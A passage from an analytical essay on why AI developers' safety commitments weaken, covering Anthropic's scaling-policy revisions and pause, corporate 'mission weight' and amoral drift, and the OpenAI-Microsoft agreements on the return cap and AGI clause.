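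He contrasts this with a requirement that worked. The policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) involving chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate to meet this requirement, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable.

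One later result fits this view. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. But a company that sets and grades its own goals can also meet them early by choosing easy ones.

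Karnofsky is not neutral. He disclosed in an earlier post, *We're not ready*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. But the problems he describes are specific, and Williams and Freund came to agree with much of the reasoning, though they at first viewed the revision rather negatively.

### Was the pressure foreseeable?

The drafters anticipated competition. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023. In the introductory post that Karnofsky quotes, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for a developer that had exhausted other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals. The developer could continue but would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that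 its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy included a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund, the company broadened the exception in 2024 to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Competition alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic rewrote the policy. If a rival had left it no choice, Anthropic could have used the exception, and it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky replies that keeping the old rules alongside a more realistic plan would have given staff two incompatible sets of priorities. He also thinks that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other developers to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to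 the overall risk, even when they added a lot. These are good reasons to rewrite the policy early, but they concern its design, so they support learning from experience as an explanation more than they support competition.

They also do not explain why the conditions were not more prominent from the start. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed". The commenter found it strange to read that phrase as excluding cases where other groups were not delaying. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

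### Could any developer say the same?

Almost any developer can name a rival that it considers less careful. In the game, dropping the safeguard is the best choice for both players, so both can defend it on the same grounds. Each developer that drops a safeguard gives the others a stronger excuse to do the same. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, and worry that some will weaken theirs without adding the new reporting that Anthropic introduced.

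Karnofsky answers that no leading developer would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it. He hopes outsiders will compare the companies' published risk reports and so push the companies to improve them.

A developer's other conduct can help show whether its stated reason for revising a commitment is real or an excuse. If it wants joint restraint, it should be willing to let others check what it does and should support laws that would bind both it and its rivals. Soon after version 3.0, Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic was doing less on regulation than its own reasoning called for.

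Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its chief executive committed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside the company by late November. A conditional promise requires this kind of visibility at rival companies too.

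### When Anthropic slowed down alone

Two months later, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which said the delay was meant to improve the company's security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

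This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, although one morning's share price is weak evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers one reason restraint might benefit a developer. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices once candidates told them this. In the game, if such a reputation adds more than 2 to the payoff of a developer that keeps its safeguard alone, keeping the safeguard becomes the better response to a rival that drops its own.

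A weaker version of the competition argument still holds. Six weeks is far less than the years the old policy might have required, and Anthropic had just listed its shares and had enormous cash reserves. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a waiting period on its own, but for only 14 days. The difference suggests how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

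Those rivals may also be more willing to slow down than Karnofsky assumed. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that in September leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. If they meant it, conditional promises are more likely to work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research first, then negotiating with China and resuming only if the talks fail, which is a conditional promise that starts with restraint.

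### Do the revisions go both ways?

If experience drives the revisions, some should make the rules stricter, and some have. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest round of evaluations had been three days late. In May 2025, the month it put its stricter security standard into effect, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to stop. After version 3.0, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

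Some changes matter more than others, however. Anthropic added demanding thresholds when its models were still far from reaching them, and it has mostly strengthened reporting and oversight since. It loosened the most burdensome obligation, the pause, as its models got closer to the thresholds. This pattern could reflect learning, since a company discovers how burdensome a rule is only when it tries to comply, or it could reflect reluctance to accept the burden.

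Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, urged people not to keep being "surprised in the same direction", in a comment quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His point has some force. If outsiders can predict that burdensome promises will loosen, the developer should have been able to predict it too, and could have promised less. Karnofsky's account is a partial answer. He assumed in 2023 that companies would push back on unachievable goals and that later versions would fix what didn't work. Targets set that high will mostly come down, which explains why the revisions loosen the policy without assuming bad faith. But it also means the original promise overstated what the company was likely to do.

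Anthropic's risk reports arguably measure danger better than the old thresholds did, and they can cover models it uses only internally, but nothing fully replaces the pause. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that found unacceptable risk but still justified a release would cause as much alarm as an actual pause. The November delay did not restore the commitment either. By July, Anthropic had written into the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

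### Telling the explanations apart

Competition, learning and dependence on a partner should leave different traces.

| Main cause | Timing | Direction | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | When rivals catch up or loosen their rules, whoever funds the developer | Looser, but tighter if rivals show restraint | Exceptions and conditions that refer to rivals |
| Learning | After tests, reviews or failed attempts to comply | Both ways | New definitions, measurements and procedures |
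| Dependence | When cash runs short or the developer needs more from its partner | Looser where the partner benefits | New rights or fewer limits for the partner |

The wording of version 3.0 fits the explanation that competition and experience drove the changes. It contains promises that depend on competitors and a new system for reporting risk, but no new rights for a cloud company or investor. The timing is less helpful because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, which makes the change hard to tie to any single event.

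Competition can also make a developer more dependent on its partner, because a developer that falls behind needs more compute. Pausing alone could make this worse. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic did so, it would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. A second or third backer would improve a developer's terms, but the developer would still face the rival that made it need the money.

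## The case that both signatories gain from dropping a term

The explanations based on dependence and competition both assume that a developer wants to keep its promise but gives it up under pressure. Sometimes no pressure is needed because both parties want to drop the term, as when the baker and her landlord both want the bakery to stay open until midnight.

### A bargain without the public

Suppose a protective term costs a developer and its partner 10 between them and is worth 50 to the public. If the public could join the talks, it could pay the signatories 15 to keep the term, and everyone would be better off than without it. Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will find such deals. But a safety rule may benefit millions of strangers. Most of them have never heard of the contract, and each would rather let somebody else pay.

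The signatories therefore keep the term only if they care enough about people outside the agreement. Let w, the *mission weight*, be how much the developer values one unit of public benefit compared with one unit of its own money. At w = 0 it cares only about money, and at w = 1 it cares about the public's gains as much as its own. If the partner cares only about money, dropping the term adds 10 − 50w to the pair's joint value, so they gain whenever w is below 0.2.

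Bargaining strength determines only how the developer and partner split the gain. Suppose the term costs the developer 4 and the partner 6. With w at 0.1, the developer counts the public's loss as 5, so it wants at least 1 in compensation for dropping the term, and the partner will pay up to 6. A developer with plenty of cash might get 5 and a desperate one barely more than 1, but they drop the term in both cases.

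If w is 0.3, the developer counts the public's loss as 15 and wants at least 11 to drop the term, which is more than the partner will pay. The term therefore stays unless the partner has leverage and the developer has nothing else to offer. In this example, dependence can explain the loss of the term only if w is above 0.2. Below that, a second cloud provider would get the developer a better price for the term, but the developer would still drop it.

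The threshold of 0.2 is the term's cost divided by its value to the public, so some terms are much more likely to be dropped than others. A return cap, for example, mostly moves money from investors to a charity. If a term costs the signatories 10 and is worth only 10 to everyone else, they gain by dropping it unless w is at least 1.

Costs also change over time. A profit cap that costs investors little while large profits seem unlikely becomes very expensive once they seem probable. If the cost in the main example doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 0.4. A developer with w = 0.3 that used to refuse will now agree to drop the term, even though it doesn't care any less.

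### How the mission weight falls

A company has no single set of values, but we can treat its w as the average w of the people who can push for a change or block it, weighted by their influence. Suppose founders whose w is 0.3 start with all the influence. If investors who care only about money acquire 40 percent of it, the average falls to 0.18. That is low enough for the company to drop the term, even though the founders' values haven't changed.

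The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments *amoral drift*. In their example, a buyer offers a high price for a "clean" company that it plans to run in a "dirty" but more profitable way. A shareholder with a few hundred shares can't affect the outcome, so she sells even if she would prefer the company to stay clean. She acts as if she gave almost no weight to the harm to others. Managers who fear such a takeover make the company dirtier before a buyer can. Others do so because they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize profit.

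The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea to private AI companies and concludes that they guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also needed scarce engineers and computing power, and like most startups they had little except stock to pay with. The article calls the employees and suppliers who hold this stock "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. The article treats venture capitalists as a smaller threat, although they also favor risk because one or two huge successes pay for all their failures.

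Employees who hold company stock lose money if a safety rule lowers the company's value. If an engineer holds $5 million of stock and a rule lowers the company's value by 10 percent, she loses $500,000. If she were paid only a salary, she would lose nothing and might welcome a rule that made the company more stable. The sums can grow quickly. OpenAI's staff sold stock in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

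The clearest example given of this power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which helped reverse the board's firing of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The account of their motives is admittedly speculative. Employees may also have liked Altman or believed that he served the mission. Microsoft's influence came partly from OpenAI's dependence on its servers rather than from a shared interest. The episode is good evidence that staff have power, but weaker evidence that stock affected their motives.

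A change of directors can suddenly lower w. Most of the directors who fired Altman soon left, and their successors came largely from government and the technology industry. The new directors may care about safety just as much, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks a company's structure should not depend on that. He argues in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the structure has to work for decades, under successors nobody can foresee.

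A company can raise money without giving up voting control. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), yet its founders kept 50.1 percent of the general vote under the structure described in its filing. Investors with few votes can still influence a company that wants a high price for its stock. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms.

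Anthropic's listing may weaken or strengthen its employees' financial motive to oppose strict safety rules. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Someone who has sold stock has less to lose from a strict rule, but she can now check the price of her remaining shares every day. The founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens any selfish motive, but a donor who wants to give away more still has a reason to want a higher share price.

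*Amoral Drift* discusses ways to counter these incentives. A company could tie stock awards to safety goals, but awards typically pay out after three years and some dangers take longer to appear. It could also issue cheap debt that converts into stock if the company abandons its mission. In the main example, a conversion that cost the signatories 15 would leave them 5 worse off if they dropped the term, even if they cared nothing for the public. The difficulty is finding enough lenders willing to accept a low return.

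### Does the legal structure matter?

Lévesque's comparison of three AI developers suggests that legal structure does not protect a company's mission. Her study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, covers Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation; OpenAI; and Anthropic, which has public benefit status and a Long-Term Benefit Trust. She concludes that, despite their different structures, all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a notice announcing the study, she adds that stock-market listings will further reduce the incentive to put the mission first, although they also allow shareholder activism and legal claims under securities law.

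The comparison is useful, but three companies with the same rivals and computing bills might behave alike because of competition. Her claim about *any* tension also goes too far. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

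Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in the same month. The same weight on its mission can explain both decisions, because losing one customer, even the federal government, might cost far less than stopping development for years.

Defenders of these structures reply that directors have legal duties to the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He said Musk's offer was so high that the directors could not have refused it without breaching their duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other interests.

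The duty therefore removes the excuse that the law demands maximum profit, but it is hard to enforce. *Amoral Drift* points out that Delaware courts rarely second-guess how directors balance competing interests, and that members of the public have no right to sue. Stockholders can sue the trustees of Anthropic's trust, but are unlikely to do so when the trustees allow something unsafe but profitable.

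Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that such overseers may give in to investors, founders and staff, partly because nobody can write an incentive scheme for benefiting humanity. They also warn that overseers who hold firm may achieve the opposite of what they want. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales by its Israeli licensee, and Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there. A high w on one side doesn't protect a term if the other side can get around it alone.

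### Promises nobody expected to keep

A sceptic would say that the people who made some terms did not drift from them, because they never meant to be bound. A promise can attract idealistic recruits and reassure regulators years before it requires any sacrifice. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where, as Ortutay notes, it had no legal force.

The cost at which a company gives up a promise helps distinguish the two. If a term is worth 50 to the public and a company keeps it at a cost of 10, its w is probably at least 0.2, unless it has another reason to keep the term, such as its reputation. If it drops the term as soon as the cost reaches 2, its w is below 0.04. A promise that has never cost the company anything is no evidence either way. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come if public benefit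 becomes costly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was one such test, and it suggests that the company meant at least some of its limits.

Drift should also leave a record of what changed, such as new owners, new directors or a much higher cost. If the promise was insincere, the people who made it abandon it the first time it gets in their way. Their private messages from the time of signing would be the best evidence of insincerity. Easy exits in the agreement are weaker evidence, since a sincere founder who is unsure about the future might want them too.

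The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Musk's company xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation but kept claiming it in court, most recently in May 2025, before the change became public. This looks suspicious, though it may have been a lawyer's oversight. Either way, a commitment that a company can drop without outsiders noticing was probably not restraining it much.

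OpenAI is harder to classify. *Amoral Drift* asks whether its founders were ever committed to safety and finds no easy answer. The founders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid a duty to maximize profit, then concluded that they could not compete without far more capital. Their commitment may have been sincere but become too expensive to keep.

### Reputation and the case for more capital

Recruits and customers can partly represent the absent public because they can go elsewhere. If dropping the term in the main example would cost the signatories 4 in lost business and harder recruiting, their net saving would be only 6, and the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.12. This works only if outsiders notice the change and care. Departures can also make things worse. Fried and Reiter observe that the seemingly most safety-minded researchers at OpenAI eventually left to start possible competitors.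 Each such departure hurts the company but also lowers the average w of those who stay.

A more fundamental reply is that dropping a term may help the public. OpenAI justified its move away from capped profits by arguing that donations and capped investments could not cover the cost of developing AGI. Suppose the public loses 50 when the term is dropped, but the money this brings in funds work worth 60 to the public. The public gains 10 overall, so even a developer with w = 1 should agree to drop the term.

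If the new work is worth only 30, the public still loses 20 overall, but the signatories gain 10 − 20w, which is positive whenever w is below 0.5. A fairly conscientious developer can therefore accept a change that harms the public if the public is partly compensated. An optimistic estimate can have the same effect, and the people who make it usually stand to gain. Kreps warned of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people really believe that their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that good.

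Outsiders have little to check such estimates against. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing only briefly covers risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus.

### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe w directly, so anyone can explain any lost term by saying that w must have been low. To be testable, the explanation must also make predictions that could turn out to be false.

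A developer's reaction to outside enforcement can help show whether it is dropping a term under pressure from its partner or because both signatories gain. A developer under pressure should welcome an enforcer, since it can then tell its partner that it has no choice. If both signatories want the term gone, they can be expected to lobby the enforcer together. Bringing in new partners should also make less difference when both signatories want the term gone than when the developer depends on one partner, and new investors may even speed up the loss of a term that limits their profits.

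| Main cause | Who asks for the change? | When does it come? | Do new partners reverse it? | Does outside enforcement prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The partner | When the developer is short of cash or needs more than its contract provides | They should slow further losses, and may help restore a term the developer values highly | Yes, with the developer's support |
| Competition | The developer | When rivals catch up or loosen their own rules | No, because the rivals remain | For a while, but the pressure continues unless the rules bind rivals too |
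| Learning | Staff who have to apply the term | After tests, reviews or failed attempts to comply | No | It may delay the change, but a well-informed enforcer should accept a better rule |
| Shared interest | Either signatory, or both | When the term becomes expensive, or after changes in ownership or the board | No, and new investors may want the same change | Yes, if the enforcer acts for the public and resists lobbying by both signatories |

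## OpenAI and Microsoft: the return cap and the AGI clause, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI signed four major agreements with Microsoft between 2019 and 2025. Over those years the return cap disappeared and the AGI clause lost most of its force. Each agreement lets us compare what OpenAI gave up with what it needed at the time and what alternatives it had.

Most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn toward profit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued that January, sets out the main financial terms as undisputed facts. Executives later testified. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents but cautioned that they were a partial record selected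 to support Musk's claims.

The terms of the AGI clause are harder to establish because the companies have published only summaries of their contracts. Some of the most important details come from press reports about unpublished documents.

### 2019: an investment both companies needed

Before 2019, OpenAI changed cloud suppliers easily. It ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, when Microsoft won it over with $50 million of computing over three years. A year later, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers for a project to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the deal would lose too much money, so OpenAI went to Google. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

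Finding someone to invest a billion dollars was harder. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that other potential investors had declined to invest, according to Quartz (2026). He had a reason to stress Microsoft's risk, but the figures support his account. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of all the money investors had contributed, so the other investors had contributed less than $180 million in total.

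Microsoft needed the deal too. In an email quoted by Confino (2024), Scott told Nadella that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft could have built a program without OpenAI, as its co-founder Bill Gates wanted. But in a June 2019 memo asking the board to approve the investment, Scott warned that this would be "time-consuming and risky", GeekWire reported from the trial.

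Under the July 2019 agreement, OpenAI received money and a supercomputer. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud supplier and could take up to $20 billion in profits, or 20 times its investment. This cap was much tighter than the 100 times allowed to first-round investors, but Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that it was still larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn more from selling cloud services to OpenAI, which the cap did not cover.

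The AGI clause was initially strong because Microsoft had no rights to technology built after AGI, and OpenAI alone decided when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that even before AGI, OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology." The clause was weak on the other features in the test for erosion, since the companies announced no outside verifier and no penalty.

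OpenAI's first concession was on openness. Its founders had said they would seek to open-source their technology for the public benefit. The 2019 contract gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

The contract also gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. Approval required a majority of investors, weighted by the amount each had invested, so Microsoft alone could block a change. This right was far more important in 2025 than in 2019.

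### 2021: a tighter cap and a softer seller

By early 2021, OpenAI had trained its GPT-3 language model on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it, and it wanted more computing power. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to Microsoft's negotiators: "We want to do everything we can to make you all commercially successful". He added that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". The passages that GeekWire quotes mention no rival offer and suggest that Altman did not expect one.

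Microsoft agreed in March to invest another $2 billion and provide more supercomputing capacity, and it got broader rights to commercialize what OpenAI built. The return cap still tightened, which shows that dependence does not always erode protective terms. Microsoft could take at most $12 billion from the new investment, or six times its money. Altman said that year that the cap was a single-digit multiple, and OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that later investors would get lower multiples.

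The tighter cap was less of a concession than it looks, because investors usually accept lower returns as a company becomes less risky. The total that Microsoft could collect also rose, from $20 billion to $32 billion. Still, OpenAI gave Microsoft commercial rights, rather than a looser cap, in exchange for the second investment.

Microsoft's executives already sensed how much influence they had. Notes from an October 2020 meeting include the words "we are effectively owning", which the judge read as presumably referring to OpenAI.

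### 2023: a cap that grows on its own

The best sworn evidence that dependence changed OpenAI's behavior concerns 2022, the year before the third agreement. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the company's most-cited goal for that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before Microsoft invested again, perhaps as much as $10 billion. No contract term changed that year, but OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing and built up its business for corporate customers. This was a change in priorities from 2019, when it chose to license technology to avoid shifting its focus to building products.

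ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the two companies were negotiating. Its success made OpenAI far more attractive to investors but greatly worsened its shortage of computing power. In January 2023, Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI probably had better alternatives to a deal with Microsoft than before, but it was now losing customers every week it went without more computing power.

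Microsoft also worried about depending on OpenAI. Nadella wrote in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had lost control of the personal computer business to Microsoft, its software supplier. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that investing was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

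In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more. It got broader rights to OpenAI's technology and, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, the right to place 20 of its engineers inside the company. The judge's order gives the cap on each investment:

| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | Maximum return | Multiple | Running total |
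|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | $32 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising from 2025 | 6 | $92 billion |

The total matches the figure in a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board that month. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, roughly seven times its money. When Musk's lawyers asked Nadella about the memo at trial, he replied that the return could just as easily have been zero.

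The new feature was that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Press accounts of the memo apply the increase to the whole $92 billion. Four increases would then bring the cap to 92 × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion, nearly 15 times the investment. The summary judgment order applies the increase only to the 2023 investment. On that reading, the $60 billion portion would grow to $124 billion and the total cap to $156 billion, or 12 times the investment.

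A fixed cap tightens over time because $60 billion in 2040 is worth less than $60 billion today. A cap that grows by 20 percent a year never tightens for an investor satisfied with a 20 percent annual return. After ten increases, the $60 billion cap would become about $370 billion. The cap's trigger had not changed, and profits above the cap still went to the nonprofit, but from 2025 the promise would weaken every January without a new agreement.

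The language about the mission stayed as firm as before. Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI company whose members included staff with shares that vested over four years, adopted a new agreement that April. According to its first page, the duty to OpenAI's mission and charter will "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the company "may never make a profit". The agreement also lets the company put all its cash into research. These terms protect directors from investors' complaints when directors choose the mission over profit, but do not require that choice, so they were compatible with a cap that was about to double.

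### How the 2023 contract defined AGI

In December 2024, The Information reported that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

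If the report is right, the companies had linked their two main protective terms, the return cap and the AGI clause. Microsoft's return was capped at $92 billion, so it could lose its rights to new technology only after OpenAI had become able to pay it nearly that amount. The clause was meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but it would then have worked more like a guarantee that investors were paid first.

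Other accounts partly conflict with this one. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes two triggers, a declaration by OpenAI's board or a set level of profitability. The difference matters because the board had a powerful threat against Microsoft if it could declare AGI alone, but almost none if it had to wait for $100 billion in profits. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which makes more sense if the board could act alone.

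Accounts also differ about when Microsoft first gained rights to AGI. Musk's lead lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement already covered it, according to Luciano-Adams. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. But Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that followed the trial, reports that the 2025 restructuring added those rights. Both could be true if the 2023 agreement defined AGI so strictly that a system most people would call AGI did not qualify. Without the text of the agreement, nobody outside the companies can say how far the clause had eroded before 2025.

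Whichever version is right, OpenAI's nonprofit board made the decision. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, but that he saw no legal obstacle.

### November 2023: who could walk away

On November 17, 2023, four directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to fire Altman, against the wishes of Microsoft, the company's largest investor. They relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Murati called Nadella and Scott with the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it.

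Within about a day, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella made the offer public on Sunday night. He later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the stock they stood to lose.

That outside option was expensive, but Microsoft could afford it and would have kept its licenses to what OpenAI had already built. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told New York magazine, in remarks that The American Bazaar quotes. Altman and his colleagues also had somewhere to go. The board had no comparable alternative. The longer it refused to back down, the closer the company came to losing the people who made it valuable.

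The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Sutskever, who had changed sides, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threats to leave far more credible.

Dependence on one partner explains only part of this. Before Nadella announced anything, many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, so the board's first problem was its own staff. Microsoft made it much easier for them to carry out the threat. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. This shows how badly Microsoft needed OpenAI's staff too, but that did not help the board, because Microsoft could hire them without the board's cooperation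 and the board could not keep them without Altman.

Microsoft then helped vet the new directors, although it had no board seat. When Altman asked by text about one candidate, Nadella answered "No". Nadella later testified that he had opposed two candidates because of their ties to competitors: Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

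Nadella said that Altman and others had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. It seems to have done so in one case, when Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined even though Smith thought that relying on him was "too risky".

No protective term changed that week, but Microsoft had now helped choose some members of the nonprofit board, which had the power to declare AGI under the AGI clause. If the board did so, Microsoft would lose access to future models. Nadella said he mostly proposed general business leaders, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

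### October 2025: the price of a signature

A year after the crisis, Thurrott's 2024 commentary *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* judged that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse", because it could not shop around among the few companies able to meet its computing needs.

OpenAI and Microsoft soon found alternatives to each other. By the time of the fourth agreement, OpenAI was also buying computing from Oracle, and SoftBank was leading a large investment in the company. Microsoft had put Anthropic's models into its office software and was offering xAI's models on its cloud.

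In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to abandon its capped-profit structure, for which it needed Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the approval rights Microsoft had held since 2019 covered such a change. At one point Microsoft had contributed 98 percent of the for-profit company's capital, so no coalition of other investors could outvote it. SoftBank's financing depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, which put OpenAI under time pressure that Microsoft did not face.

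This was close to a textbook hold-up, except that Microsoft's leverage came from its power to withhold approval rather than from its data centers, so adding a second or third cloud provider could not have removed it. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is some evidence of restraint, but a partner may get what it wants without refusing if everyone knows it can refuse.

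The final agreement, signed on October 28, gave each side a good deal:

| OpenAI gained | Microsoft gained |
|---|---|
| Consent to the restructuring | About 27 percent of the company, with no cap on returns |
| Freedom to choose other cloud providers without offering Microsoft the business first | $250 billion of additional cloud purchases |
| The right to develop some products with other companies | Rights to models through 2032, including those built after AGI |
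| The right to release some models for others to download and run | Freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners |
| Control over its consumer hardware | Outside verification of any declaration of AGI |

The two companies' banks valued OpenAI very differently, and their figures give a rough measure of how hard Microsoft pushed. After one yearly increase, Microsoft's maximum return was $104 billion to $110 billion. That was about 30 percent of OpenAI at the $353 billion estimated by OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, but about 60 percent at the top of the range from Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley. The companies settled on 32.5 percent, which later investments diluted to 27 percent. Microsoft could apparently have asked for much more stock, but it may have accepted less because the stock had no cap and came with the other rights.

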